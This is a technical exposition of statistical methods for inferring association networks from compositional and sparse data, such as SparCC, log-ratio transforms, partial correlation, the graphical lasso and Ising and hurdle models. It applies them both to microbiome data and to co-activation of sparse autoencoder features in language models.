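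Friedman and Alm measure dominance by the effective number of taxa, $\exp(-\sum_i x_i \ln x_i)$. It equals the number of taxa when all are equally common and approaches 1 when a single taxon makes up nearly all of the sample. In the example with three taxa, it is 1.8 in the first sample and 1.4 in the second. They recommend applying ordinary correlation to shares only when the effective number is at least 50. Having thousands of taxa does not help if a few of them make up most of each sample. In one of their simulated communities, a negative association between two taxa appeared positive once a third taxon had become dominant enough. Rank correlations did only slightly better.

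Comparing the network with one built from shuffled data does not solve this either. Taxa that truly rise and fall together act like one large taxon and make the closure effect worse. Shuffling each taxon's counts separately breaks up this group, so the shuffled table may contain fewer false links than the real one, and the analyst will trust the real network too much.

### Recovering correlations from log-ratios

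Closure leaves ratios intact. B and C are equally common in both samples of the example, whether one looks at cells or shares, because the total cancels: $x_i/x_j = a_i/a_j$, where $a_i$ is the absolute amount. In the 1980s Aitchison built a method on this fact. Its basic quantity is the log-ratio variance, the variance of $\log(x_i/x_j)$ across samples. Writing $\omega_i^2$ for the variance of $\log a_i$ and $\rho_{ij}$ for the correlation between $\log a_i$ and $\log a_j$,

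$$t_{ij} = \mathrm{Var}\!\left(\log\frac{x_i}{x_j}\right) = \omega_i^2 + \omega_j^2 - 2\rho_{ij}\,\omega_i\,\omega_j.$$

The left side is computed from the shares, while the right side depends on the hidden absolute amounts. If two taxa keep a constant ratio, $t_{ij}$ is zero. Other values are hard to interpret alone. A value of 0.1 could mean that two taxa vary widely but are closely linked, or that they barely vary and aren't linked at all. The equations can't be solved for the correlations because there are more unknowns than equations. Fifty taxa give 1,225 equations, one for each pair, but have 1,225 unknown correlations and 50 unknown variances.

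SparCC, the algorithm that Friedman and Alm introduced, gets round this with an approximation. It adds up the log-ratio variances of each taxon with all the others and drops the correlation terms, on the assumption that they roughly cancel:

$$T_i = \sum_{j\neq i} t_{ij} \approx (D-1)\,\omega_i^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\omega_j^2.$$

There are now as many equations as unknowns, and the solution is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i T_i}{2(D-1)}, \qquad \omega_i^2 \approx \frac{T_i - S}{D-2}.$$

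SparCC puts these variances back into the equation for $t_{ij}$ to get a correlation for every pair. It then excludes the most strongly correlated pair from the sums and solves again. It repeats this until no remaining pair exceeds a threshold or it reaches a set number of rounds.

An example with five taxa shows why the repetition helps. Suppose all five log abundances have a variance of 1 and only taxa 1 and 2 are correlated, at 0.8. Then $t_{12}$ is 0.4 and every other $t_{ij}$ is 2. The initial solution gives taxa 1 and 2 a variance of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.67, and it gives uncorrelated pairs correlations of −0.16 or 0.12. When SparCC leaves out the pair 1–2 and solves again, it recovers the true variances of 1 and the true correlation of 0.8. With 50 taxa, the initial estimate of that correlation would already be 0.79.

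SparCC assumes that a taxon's correlations with the others average out to about zero. Friedman and Alm report that it still works when 30% of all pairs are strongly correlated, which they describe as a strong violation of this assumption. But their simulations made positive and negative correlations equally likely, which kept the average near zero and made the test easier. If every taxon doubles in some samples, the correlations between absolute amounts all rise, but the ratios don't change, so SparCC's estimates stay the same. Lovell and colleagues object that the method in effect assumes a constant expected total. In their yeast data, most pairs had strong positive correlations in absolute amounts, a pattern SparCC would miss.

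### Choosing a reference

Another approach is to divide every share by a common reference before taking logarithms. The additive log-ratio uses a single component as the reference, such as taxon $D$, which gives $\log(x_i/x_D) = \log a_i - \log a_D$. If the absolute amount of the reference never changes, this recovers the absolute amounts of the others up to a constant. If the amount changes, the reference becomes a common divisor of the kind Pearson warned about. The log-ratios of two independent taxa again have a correlation of 0.5 when the reference is independent of both and all three are equally variable on the log scale.

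The centred log-ratio divides by the geometric mean of all the components:

$$\mathrm{clr}(x)_i = \log x_i - \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} \log x_j.$$

Using the geometric mean as the reference prevents one abundant taxon from dominating it, since each taxon contributes equally on the log scale. However, the transformed values in each sample sum to zero, so the argument about row sums applies to them too. With equal variances, their correlations average $-1/(D-1)$, which is negligible for hundreds of taxa but not for five. *How should we measure proportionality on relative gene expression data?* (Erb and Notredame, 2016) adds that the geometric mean is close to an unchanging reference only if most components stay the same across samples, and that results depend partly on which components the analyst includes.

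Proportionality gives up on recovering correlations and measures how nearly constant the ratio of two components is. Lovell and colleagues divide the log-ratio variance by the variance of one of the two logarithms. The result is zero for a constant ratio, but *Linear and nonlinear correlation estimators unveil undescribed taxa interactions in microbiome data* objects that it changes when one swaps the two taxa. Erb and Notredame prefer a symmetric version:

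$$\rho_p = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(A_i - A_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(A_i)+\mathrm{Var}(A_j)} = \frac{2r}{\beta + 1/\beta}.$$

Here $A_i$ and $A_j$ are log abundances, $r$ is their correlation and $\beta$ is the ratio of their standard deviations. If two taxa are perfectly correlated on the log scale but one has twice the standard deviation of the other, $\rho_p$ is 0.8 rather than 1, because the ratio of their abundances is not constant.

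The numerator does not depend on the total, but the denominator does. An analyst who has only shares must compute the denominator from values relative to some reference, and a reference that varies can create false proportionality. Erb and Notredame calculated that a cut-off of 0.99 is enough to exclude pairs whose true $\rho_p$ is below 0.98 if the pair's average variance is at least five times that of the reference.

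| Method | What it assumes or requires |
|---|---|
| Log-ratio variance | nothing about the total, but only values near zero have a clear meaning |
| SparCC | many taxa, whose correlations with each other average about zero |
| Additive log-ratio | a reference whose absolute amount does not change |
| Centred log-ratio | most taxa unchanged, and enough of them |
| Proportionality | a suitable reference for the scale, and an interest in constant ratios only |

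### Zeros and logarithms

All five rows of the table also require every value to be nonzero, since zero has no logarithm. Lovell and colleagues met this requirement by discarding every messenger RNA with a zero or missing value. They lost very little data this way. Lovell, Chua and McGrath (2020), in *Counts*, tabulate a version of the yeast data with 56 zeros among about 48,500 entries, or 0.1%. In an SAE table, about 99.9% of the entries are zero, and dropping every feature with a zero would leave no features.

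The usual solution is to replace each zero with a small number called a pseudocount, but adding the same number to every count creates a new artefact. Suppose two taxa are absent from two samples, one with 10,000 reads and the other with 50,000. After adding 1 to every count and dividing by the total, both taxa appear about five times as common in the smaller sample, so they seem to vary together. SparCC avoids this by drawing plausible shares at random from a distribution based on the counts. It repeats the whole calculation (100 times in the original study) and takes the median correlation for each pair. This method still treats every taxon as present in every sample, at least at a low level, and Friedman and Alm advise leaving out very rare taxa.

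Small positive counts also distort $\rho_p$. If one taxon is always a third as common as another, it cannot have exactly a third as many reads when the other has only 1 or 2. Lovell, Chua and McGrath rounded perfectly proportional amounts to whole numbers and found that $\rho_p$ fell below 1, and in one case below zero. SAE activations are continuous, so rounding doesn't affect them, but zeros are a much bigger problem.

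Suppose each feature has a constant magnitude $M$ when active, and a pseudocount $\varepsilon$ replaces zeros. The logarithm of feature A is then $\log\varepsilon + B_A \log(M/\varepsilon)$, where $B_A$ is 1 if the feature fires and 0 if not. This is the on/off variable $B_A$ rescaled and shifted, so the correlation between two log activations is exactly $\varphi$. If the two features fire at equal rates, $\rho_p$ is also $\varphi$. Varying magnitudes change this only a little when $\varepsilon$ is small. On the natural log scale, activations between 1 and 10 span 2.3 units, while a pseudocount of one millionth is 13.8 units below 1.

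Centring makes almost no difference either. With 134 of 131,000 features active, the average logarithm is only about 0.01 above the pseudocount's logarithm, and doubling the number of active features would raise it by another 0.01. The log-ratio method therefore reduces to phi, with the same ceiling and the same shortage of joint firings.

Some methods instead transform only the positive values and leave the zeros alone. The reference is then the geometric mean of the active features, so a feature with the same activation on two tokens can get different values depending on which other features are active and how strongly. Small activations may also become negative after the log transform, which places them below inactive features. Adding a constant to the values of all active features prevents this, but the analyst has to choose the constant, and its size affects the results much as the size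 of a pseudocount does. Using only tokens where both features are active avoids this choice but leaves too little data. Two independent features that each fire on 0.1% of tokens fire together on about one token in a million, and estimating a variance requires at least two such tokens.

### Fixed counts in TopK autoencoders

SAE activations have no fixed sum, so they do not need this remedy in the first place. But the fixed count of $k$ active features per token in a TopK SAE puts the on/off table under a constraint of the same form. The firing indicators $B_1, \dots, B_d$ of the $d$ features add up to $k$, so every row of their covariance matrix adds up to zero. If all the features fire equally often, the average phi is

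$$\bar\varphi = -\frac{1}{d-1},$$

or about −0.00006 for 16,384 features. This is a derivation, and published measurements of the effect in trained SAEs are hard to find. *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) remarks that the correlation structure between SAE features has received less attention than the meaning of individual ones.

The effect is far too small to detect in a single pair. The chi-squared statistic $N\varphi^2$ would reach the usual threshold of 3.84 only after about a billion independent tokens. Otherwise unrelated features fire together about $1/k$ less often than independence predicts, which is 2% for $k = 50$.

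Real associations make the constraint more noticeable. Suppose that $k = 50$ and that one of the 16,384 features has ten partners, each with a phi of 0.5. These correlations add up to 5, so its correlations with the other 16,373 features must add up to −6. When the feature fires, its partners take about five of the 49 remaining places, and every other feature overlaps with it about 12% less often than chance predicts, on average. A tight cluster of positive links will always produce a faint background of negative ones in a TopK graph, even if the model isn't suppressing any features.

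The number $d$ should include only features that sometimes fire, which can be far fewer than the dictionary's nominal size. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on Evo 1, a model of DNA sequences, and found that a minority of high-variance features filled the top $k$. Over 70% of the features never entered it, even with centred activations. With 70% of 16,384 features dead, the average phi would be −0.0002, which is still tiny.

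Dense features are a more serious matter. Survey statisticians have studied an equivalent problem, in which they select people independently with unequal probabilities but keep only the samples of exactly the right size. Boistard, Lopuhaä and Ruiz-Gazen (2012), in *Approximation of rejective sampling inclusion probabilities and application to high order correlations*, extend a formula by Jaroslav Hájek for how often two people appear in the same sample. For features it reads

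$$p_{AB} \approx p_A\,p_B\left[1 - \frac{(1-p_A)(1-p_B)}{V}\right], \qquad V = \sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i(1-p_i),$$

and it follows that

$$\varphi \approx -\frac{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}}{V}.$$

Features that fire on nearly every token occupy places but add almost nothing to $V$. In the extreme case, if nine of ten places always went to the same nine features, only one place would be left for all the other features, so no two of them could fire together.

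In a less extreme case, suppose $k = 50$ and 20 features each fire on half the tokens. $V$ is then about 45, and two of these dense features have a phi of −0.006 even if they are otherwise unrelated. An analyst who draws edges only above some strength would not notice this, but with a million independent tokens the chi-squared statistic is about 31, so an analyst who tests for significance would report a negative link. If $k = 10$ and 16 features fire on half the tokens, $V$ is only 6. The phi between two dense features is then about −0.04, and two unrelated rare features overlap about a sixth less often than the hypergeometric model predicts. This setting is realistic, since McDougall and colleagues trained some SAEs with about ten active features per token. Using Hájek's formula for the expected overlap instead of $p_A p_B$ would remove most of the bias.

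### Designs without a fixed count

Not every SAE that uses TopK has exactly $k$ active features per token. *Llama Scope* (2024) first sets negative values to zero and then keeps the $k$ largest, so a token with fewer than $k$ positive values has fewer than $k$ active features. BatchTopK, which Levinson's SAEs use, relaxes the constraint much further. It selects the largest values across a whole batch, so any one token may have more or fewer than $k$. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* replaces this selection with a fixed threshold after training, and a table made with that threshold has no fixed total per token or per batch. The same is true of JumpReLU. Training may still reduce overlap between features, because redundant activity is wasteful, but arithmetic does not require it.

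*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) considers a fixed $k$ a key drawback of TopK, since difficult tokens could use more features than easy ones. For measuring association, a variable count has a cost of its own. If $\bar n$ is the average number of active features per token and $c$ is the standard deviation of that number divided by its mean, otherwise unrelated rare features with equal firing rates overlap

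$$\frac{E[n(n-1)]}{E[n]^2} = 1 + c^2 - \frac{1}{\bar n}$$

times as often as independence predicts. (The factor $1 + c^2$ for tokens with many active features left out the last term, which is negligible when $c$ is large.) TopK has $c = 0$ and falls short by $1/k$. Fully independent features have $c^2$ very close to $1/\bar n$, and the two terms cancel. With 80 active features on average, any $c$ above 0.11 produces too much overlap, and $c = 0.5$ produces 24% too much, compared with 1% too little for TopK. So an analyst who switches from TopK to BatchTopK or JumpReLU to get rid of the false negative links may well end up with a larger number of false positive ones.

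Softmax attention, by contrast, is subject to closure in full. An attention head decides how much each earlier token contributes to the current one by turning a list of scores $s_i$ into positive weights that add up to 1. If one token takes most of the weight, the weights of the others rise and fall together, just like the minor taxa in a dominated community. Log-ratios work well here because softmax weights are never exactly zero (apart from rounding and tokens that the head is not allowed to see), and

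$$\log\frac{w_i}{w_j} = s_i - s_j.$$

Unlike the ecologist, an analyst with access to the model can also correlate the scores directly, before they are divided by the total.

Normalisation layers impose a related constraint on activation vectors. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, so before any learned rescaling the entries add up to zero and their squares have a fixed total. If the entries have equal variances, the average correlation between them in a vector of 2,000 numbers is −0.0005. Root-mean-square normalisation doesn't subtract the mean and fixes only the sum of squares, which forces negative correlations between the squares but not between the entries.

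As with microbes, the exception is a dominant component. When a massive activation grows, it takes up more of the fixed sum of squares and every other entry shrinks, so the sizes of unrelated entries become correlated. An SAE that takes such vectors as input could pass this correlation on to its features, so that many of them weaken together. Removing the dominant direction before training, as Delisle and Tan do, would help only if it came before the normalisation, because afterwards the other entries have already shrunk.

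## Partial correlation and the removal of indirect links

Suppose that medicine is the topic of 10% of a corpus. Two features fire only on medical tokens, each on 1% of them and independently of the other, so each has a firing rate of 0.1%. In a million tokens they will fire together about 10 times, ten times as often as expected by chance. Phi is only 0.009, but Fisher's exact test gives this overlap a p-value of about 1 in 10 million. If the topic has 1,000 features like these, it creates almost half a million links, all of them indirect.

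### Holding the topic fixed

Partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two variables after a linear adjustment for others. The analyst predicts A from the topic by linear regression, predicts B in the same way, and correlates the two sets of prediction errors. With only one variable T to adjust for, the result is

$$r_{AB\cdot T} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AT}\,r_{BT}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AT}^2)(1-r_{BT}^2)}}.$$

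If T is 1 on medical tokens and 0 elsewhere, its correlation with each feature is 0.095. The product of the two correlations is 0.009, the same as $r_{AB}$, so the partial correlation is zero.

To adjust every pair for all the other variables at once, the analyst inverts the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The inverse, $\Omega = \Sigma^{-1}$, is the precision matrix, and its entries $\omega_{ij}$ give the partial correlations as $-\omega_{ij}/\sqrt{\omega_{ii}\,\omega_{jj}}$. For the example, with the variables scaled to unit variance and in the order A, T, B,

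$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.095 & 0.009\\ 0.095 & 1 & 0.095\\ 0.009 & 0.095 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.009 & -0.096 & 0\\ -0.096 & 1.018 & -0.096\\ 0 & -0.096 & 1.009\end{pmatrix}.$$

For Gaussian data, a zero in this matrix means that two variables are conditionally independent: once the others are known, neither tells us anything more about the other. The reason is visible in the Gaussian density, which (for variables with mean zero) is proportional to

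$$\exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\omega_{ij}\,x_i x_j\Big).$$

If $\omega_{AB} = 0$, no term contains both $x_A$ and $x_B$. The density then splits into one factor without $x_A$ and another without $x_B$, so the two variables are conditionally independent.

In *Sparse and compositionally robust inference of microbial ecological networks*, Kurtz, Mueller and colleagues (2014) give an example in which no cut-off on ordinary correlation recovers the correct graph. They simulated 500 samples of four taxa, where the only links were direct influences of taxon 3 on the other three. A cut-off of 0.35 added a false link between taxa 2 and 4, while a cut-off of 0.5 lost the true link between taxa 1 and 3. The inverse covariance matrix gave the correct graph.

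### When the topic is missing or badly measured

An activation table has no column for "medicine", but at best a feature that approximates the topic. If that feature's correlation with the true topic is $\rho$, and its errors are unrelated to A and B, adjusting for it leaves about $1-\rho^2$ of the indirect correlation. For example, a feature that fires on a random half of the medical tokens and nowhere else has $\rho = 0.69$, so 53% of the indirect correlation remains. On the tokens where this feature does not fire, A and B still fire together about five times in a million tokens, 19 times more often than chance predicts for those tokens.

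Loh and Wainwright (2012), in *Structure estimation for discrete graphical models*, point out that regressions on corrupted observations stay biased even with infinite data, unless the method corrects for the corruption. More text alone therefore does not remove the bias.

If there is no topic feature at all, the other medical features can partly stand in for it. With $m$ others of the same kind, the partial correlation between A and B is

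$$\frac{r_{AB}}{1 + m\,r_{AB}},$$

or 0.0047 for $m = 100$ and 0.0009 for $m = 1{,}000$. The latter is slightly less than the sampling error of a correlation from a million independent tokens, so the false link would usually escape notice. However, every pair of medical features now has a small non-zero partial correlation. This is awkward for the usual estimators, which assume that most entries of the precision matrix are exactly zero.

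### Estimating the matrix

*Dependence Modeling in Ultra High Dimensions with Vine Copulas* (2017) notes two problems with direct inversion. The inverse of a sample covariance matrix generally has no exact zeros, so it doesn't give a sparse graph, and no inverse exists if there are more variables than observations. Ecologists nearly always have fewer observations than variables. A million tokens are enough in principle for 131,000 features, but that is fewer than eight tokens per feature, and a feature that never fires makes the matrix singular (impossible to invert) however long the text is.

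The graphical lasso adds a penalty on the size of the entries. It finds the matrix $\Omega$ that maximises

$$\log\det\Omega - \mathrm{tr}(S\,\Omega) - \lambda\sum_{i,j}|\omega_{ij}|,$$

where $S$ is the sample covariance matrix. The first two terms measure how well a Gaussian model with precision matrix $\Omega$ fits the data. The penalty sets small entries to exactly zero, and a larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser graph. The algorithm of Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2007), in *Sparse inverse covariance estimation with the lasso*, works as follows:

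1. Start with $S$ as the estimate of the covariance matrix and add $\lambda$ to its diagonal.
2. Take one variable and fit a penalised regression of it on all the others, using the current estimate in place of the raw covariances.
3. Use the coefficients to update that variable's row and column.
4. Move to the next variable, and keep cycling until the estimate stops changing. Then compute the precision matrix from the stored coefficients.

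The nodewise lasso is simpler. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, start from the fact that in the best linear prediction of variable $a$ from all the others, the coefficient of $b$ is $-\omega_{ab}/\omega_{aa}$. It is therefore zero exactly when the precision matrix has a zero there. They run a separate regression for each variable and choose the coefficients $\theta$ to minimise

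$$\frac{1}{n}\,\lVert X_a - X\theta\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_b|\theta_b|.$$

The analyst then links two variables if either regression selects the other variable, or, more strictly, if both do. Choosing the $\lambda$ that predicts best on held-out data gives too many links. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that even if only one pair in the table is correlated, the probability of finding the wrong neighbours for a member of that pair approaches 1 as the data grow. A heavier penalty can recover the true graph, provided each variable has few neighbours, the true partial correlations are not too small, and no variable is almost a linear combination of others.

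The number of rows these methods need grows roughly as $d^3\log p$, where $p$ is the number of variables and $d$ is the largest number of neighbours of any variable. Dictionary size therefore has little effect: going from 16,000 to 1 million features raises the requirement by about 43%, while doubling $d$ multiplies it by eight. This makes a graph hard to recover when it contains a hub, such as a topic feature linked to hundreds of narrower features.

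Friedman and colleagues solved problems with 1,000 variables in about a minute, and the nodewise version was about three times faster in their tests. Luo, Song and Witten (2014), in *Sure Screening for Gaussian Graphical Models*, say that computing time usually grows with the cube of the number of variables. Scaling up from one minute, 131,000 features would have taken more than four years on the 2007 processor, though the nodewise regressions can at least run in parallel.

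Luo and colleagues also describe a shortcut. Deleting every entry of $S$ smaller than $\lambda$ in absolute value leaves a graph with the same connected components as the graphical lasso solution, so an analyst can find the components first and solve each separately. However, rare features have such small correlations that a conventional $\lambda$ would remove every link. In the medical example, any $\lambda$ above 0.095 removes all the links, while any smaller value gives the correct graph for A, B and T, at least with unlimited data.

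A cut-off on phi anywhere between 0.009 and 0.095 would also give the correct graph here, because the direct links are much stronger than the indirect one. Luo and colleagues likewise found that thresholding the correlations did about as well as the graphical and nodewise lasso in simulations with 200 variables and 50 observations. The four-taxon example from Kurtz and colleagues shows that thresholding isn't always reliable, but it is a useful first step for a large dictionary because it takes little computation.

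### Choosing the penalty by resampling

Because the graph depends so much on $\lambda$, analysts often check which links recur in random subsamples. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, use these frequencies to limit false discoveries. The analyst draws many subsamples, commonly 100 of half the rows each, fits the graph on every one, and keeps the links that appear in more than a set share $\pi$ of them. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) reports a recommended range for $\pi$ of 0.6 to 0.9. If each subsample yields $q$ links on average out of $M$ possible pairs, the expected number of false links that survive is at most

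$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,M}.$$

With $\pi = 0.9$ and 8.6 billion pairs, a method could select 100,000 links per subsample and the expected number of false links in the final graph would still be below two. But this guarantee assumes that all unlinked pairs are equally likely to be selected by mistake, which is implausible when firing rates differ a thousandfold. It also covers only links that arise by chance, whereas the link between A and B would keep recurring across subsamples if the topic were not measured. For text, the subsamples should consist of whole documents, because otherwise a coincidence of two bursts will appear in nearly every subsample.

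Liu, Roeder and Wasserman (2010), in *Stability Approach to Regularization Selection (StARS) for High Dimensional Graphical Models*, use subsamples to choose the smallest penalty $\lambda$ that still gives a sparse and repeatable graph. If a link appears in a share $f$ of the subsamples, its instability is $2f(1-f)$. StARS keeps the average instability over all pairs below a tolerance, usually 0.05. It aims to include all the true links, so the graph is likely to contain some false ones too.

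That tolerance is far too high for a large dictionary. An average of 0.05 would allow a tenth of all pairs to be linked in only half the subsamples, which is about 860 million pairs in a dictionary of 131,000 features.

### Fixed totals and the singular matrix

Closure causes a further problem for any method based on the precision matrix. Because centred log-ratios add up to zero in every sample, their covariance matrix has no inverse.

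SPIEC-EASI, the method of Kurtz and colleagues, deals with this by approximation. It adds 1 to every count, applies the centred log-ratio, estimates the graph with either the graphical or the nodewise lasso, and chooses $\lambda$ by StARS with subsamples of 80%. Kurtz and colleagues justify using the transformed data by the relation

$$\Gamma = G\,\Sigma\,G, \qquad G = I - \tfrac{1}{p}J,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the covariance matrix of the transformed values, $\Sigma$ that of the logarithms of the absolute amounts, $I$ the identity matrix and $J$ a matrix of ones. With many taxa, $G$ is close to the identity, so they treat $\Gamma$ as an estimate of $\Sigma$. The penalty then ensures that the solution has an inverse.

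The approximation can fail even with many taxa. For example, if all log abundances have equal variances and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, multiplying by $G$ on both sides removes this shared correlation completely, whether there are 50 taxa or 50,000. SPIEC-EASI therefore depends on an assumption much like SparCC's, that correlations roughly average out to zero. The review *Bioinformatic tools for microbiome analysis* calls SPIEC-EASI the most widely used network method that accounts for closure.

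A TopK SAE has the same problem in its on/off table. If exactly $k$ features are active on each token and we know the state of all but two, we also know how many of those two are active. If only one is, knowing the state of either feature tells us the state of the other. Conditioning on all the other features would therefore make any two features look perfectly exclusive. The lasso avoids this in practice because the effect appears only in a regression that uses nearly every feature in the dictionary.

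### Why zeros break the link with independence

Partial correlation adjusts for other variables linearly. This is enough for Gaussian data, because the average of one variable given the others is a linear function of them. It was also enough for the medical example, but only because T takes two values, and a straight line can pass through any two points.

Partial correlation can fail badly with two topics. Suppose French text and legal text each make up 10% of a corpus, independently, so that 1% is both. Features A and B each fire on 10% of the French legal tokens, independently of each other, and nowhere else. Their phi is 0.099. They are independent if we hold both topics fixed, but their partial correlation given both topics is 0.083. The linear adjustment removes only a sixth of the correlation because it adds separate effects for French and legal text, and can't represent a feature that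 fires only on text that is both.

Loh and Wainwright showed that, for on/off data, the inverse covariance matrix has a zero for every pair without a direct link if the graph is a tree, or more generally if single nodes are enough to separate its parts. For a ring of four on/off variables, each linked to its two neighbours, the inverse had no zeros. Adding a column for the product of two opposite variables made the entry for the other opposite pair zero. In the example with French and law, a column for their product would also make the partial correlation zero. But a dictionary of 131,000 features has 8.6 billion such products, so an analyst can add only a few well-chosen ones.

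### Models that allow for the zeros

The standard model for on/off data is the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. With $x_i = 1$ for an active feature and 0 for a silent one, it is

$$P(x) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \theta_i x_i + \sum_{i<j}\theta_{ij}\,x_i x_j\Big).$$

Each $\theta_{ij}$ is the log odds ratio between features $i$ and $j$ with all the others held fixed, and it is zero when the two are not linked. The constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 requires a sum over every possible on/off pattern. Ravikumar, Wainwright and Lafferty (2010), in *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression*, avoid computing it by fitting a penalised logistic regression for each feature, much as in the nodewise lasso. They prove that this method finds the right graph with a number of rows proportional to $d^3\log p$, under conditions similar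 to those for Gaussian data.

Logistic regression can handle the French legal features because each topic multiplies the odds of firing, so the odds can be negligible with one topic and substantial with both. The exact coefficients would be infinite, as odds ratios are for nested features, but the penalty keeps them finite. However, the method requires a lot of computation. Ravikumar and colleagues bound it by $\max(n,p)\,p^3$, which is about $2\times10^{21}$ operations for a million tokens and 131,000 features.

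The Ising model ignores magnitudes. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional zero-inflated network estimation for microbiome data*, include them in a method called COZINE. It uses a hurdle model, which treats whether a taxon is present and how abundant it is when present as two separate but related variables. Let $v$ hold the on/off values and $y$ the transformed abundances, with zeros left as zeros. The density is then proportional to

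$$\exp\big(v^{T}Gv + v^{T}Hy - \tfrac{1}{2}\,y^{T}Ky\big).$$

Here the matrix $G$ contains the links between presences, $K$ the links between abundances, and $H$ the links between the presence of one taxon and the abundance of another. A pair of taxa has no link only if all four of its parameters, $g_{ij}$, $h_{ij}$, $h_{ji}$ and $k_{ij}$, are zero, so COZINE penalises them as a group. When zeros have their own bin, mutual information splits into four parts that correspond to these parameters.

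Hurdle models suit SAE features well because they need no pseudocount and would let an analyst skip the log-ratio step. However, $K$ depends on tokens where both features are active, and the medical pair has only about ten such tokens in a million.

*HARMONIES* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) assumes instead that some zeros are taxa the sequencer missed. To separate these from real absences, it fits a zero-inflated version of the negative binomial, a common distribution for counts. It then replaces the presumed misses with estimated abundances and applies the graphical lasso to the logarithms. This makes sense for sequencing, but zeros in an SAE table are repeatable, so replacing them would add activations that never occurred.

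Yoon, Gaynanova and Müller (2019), in *Microbial Networks in SPRING*, instead assume that each column comes from a hidden Gaussian variable that is visible only above a threshold, a model called a truncated Gaussian copula. The share of zeros determines the threshold. SPRING calculates Kendall's $\tau$ for each pair of columns, converts it by formula to the hidden correlation that would produce it, and passes the hidden correlations to the nodewise lasso and StARS.

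The idea looks attractive for JumpReLU features, which have a real threshold, and it removes the low ceiling on correlations between rare features. For the medical pair, the hidden correlation is about 0.25, compared with a phi of 0.009. But it can introduce a new error. Suppose a topic feature fires on exactly the medical tokens, with a strength unrelated to A and B. The conversion then gives a hidden correlation of about 0.71 between the topic and each of them. Because 0.71 squared is about 0.5, well above 0.25, the partial correlation between A and B is about −0.5, and two features that are independent within the topic appear to suppress each other. Under the copula model, features this closely tied to a topic would fire together mostly where the topic is strongest, and therefore far more often than A and B do, but this does not happen when the topic is simply on or off.

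FlashWeave, which Tackmann, Matias Rodrigues and von Mering (2019) introduced in *Rapid Inference of Direct Interactions in Large-Scale Ecological Networks*, avoids fitting one model to the whole table. In its faster mode, it sorts the values into a few categories and tests conditional mutual information, which is the mutual information between A and B within each combination of values of the conditioning variables $C$, averaged over those combinations:

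$$I(A;B\mid C) = \sum_{c} P(c)\sum_{a,b} P(a,b\mid c)\,\log_2\frac{P(a,b\mid c)}{P(a\mid c)\,P(b\mid c)}.$$

This is zero for the medical pair given its topic, and for the French legal pair given both of its topics, without assuming linear relationships. FlashWeave's more sensitive mode uses partial correlations and loses this advantage. According to *A global survey of prokaryotic genomes reveals the eco-evolutionary pressures driving horizontal gene transfer*, FlashWeave first picks likely confounders for each pair from their simple associations, then checks whether the link remains after conditioning on them. The study ran it on 95,422 taxa, close to the size of an SAE dictionary, with up to three conditioning variables at a time.

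The limit of three conditioning variables keeps the tests manageable, but a link that arises from four separate topics can remain. Even three on/off variables split the tokens into eight groups, so a pair of features that fire together only ten times will have few or no joint firings in most groups. FlashWeave can also include metadata such as habitat as extra nodes. The equivalent for a corpus would be a column recording each document's source, which often indicates the topic better than any feature does.

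None of these refinements guarantees a correct graph. In *From 16S rDNA-seq count data to microbial interactions*, Mariotto, Baldan and colleagues (2026) compared 18 methods on simulated communities and found that the methods gave valid results only in a narrow and often unrealistic range of conditions.

### Links that conditioning creates or hides

Adjusting for another variable can create a spurious link. Suppose that A and B fire independently, each on 1% of tokens, and that a feature C in a later layer fires whenever either of them does. A and B have a correlation of zero, but their partial correlation given C is −0.99, because if C is active and A is not, B must be. This is Berkson's paradox again, caused here by adjusting for a third variable instead of by dropping rows. The same pattern can appear in microbe data if one species grows on the waste of either of two others.

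The precision matrix is correct here, because A and B are dependent once C is known. The link is spurious only if the analyst wants to know whether one affects the other. A simple precaution is to require an association both before and after conditioning. This removes the link between A and B, but it also discards real links that a third variable cancels out. When the question is about an earlier layer, it is better to leave later layers out of the conditioning set.

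Near-duplicate features cause the opposite error, a missing link. Suppose A and A′ have a correlation of 0.95 because the SAE has split one concept into two similar features, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with B. The partial correlation between A and B given A′ is only 0.09, as is the one between A′ and B given A. The graph will show a strong link between A and A′ but perhaps none between either of them and B. If the duplicates are exact, the covariance matrix is singular and, as Meinshausen and Bühlmann note, the data no longer determine which links exist.

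Stability selection can make this worse. The lasso tends to select whichever duplicate predicts B slightly better, and that may change from one subsample to the next. If each duplicate is selected in half the subsamples, both fall below a threshold of 0.6, and B loses its link to the pair even though every subsample linked it to one of them. Merging features with a high Jaccard index before estimating the graph prevents this.

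## Simulated microbial communities whose true network is known

Nobody has a complete list of which species in a real microbial community affect each other, so ecologists can't check an inferred network edge by edge. In a simulation, the researcher first creates a network of interactions, then runs equations for how the species grow under it and records the abundances once they settle. Repeating this under varied conditions gives a table of samples. The researcher then applies an association method to the table alone and compares the resulting edges with the original network.

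### Scoring an inferred network

A pair of taxa is a true positive (TP) if both networks link it and a true negative (TN) if neither does. It is a false positive (FP) if only the inferred network links it, and a false negative (FN) if only the true one does. The usual scores are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN},$$

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

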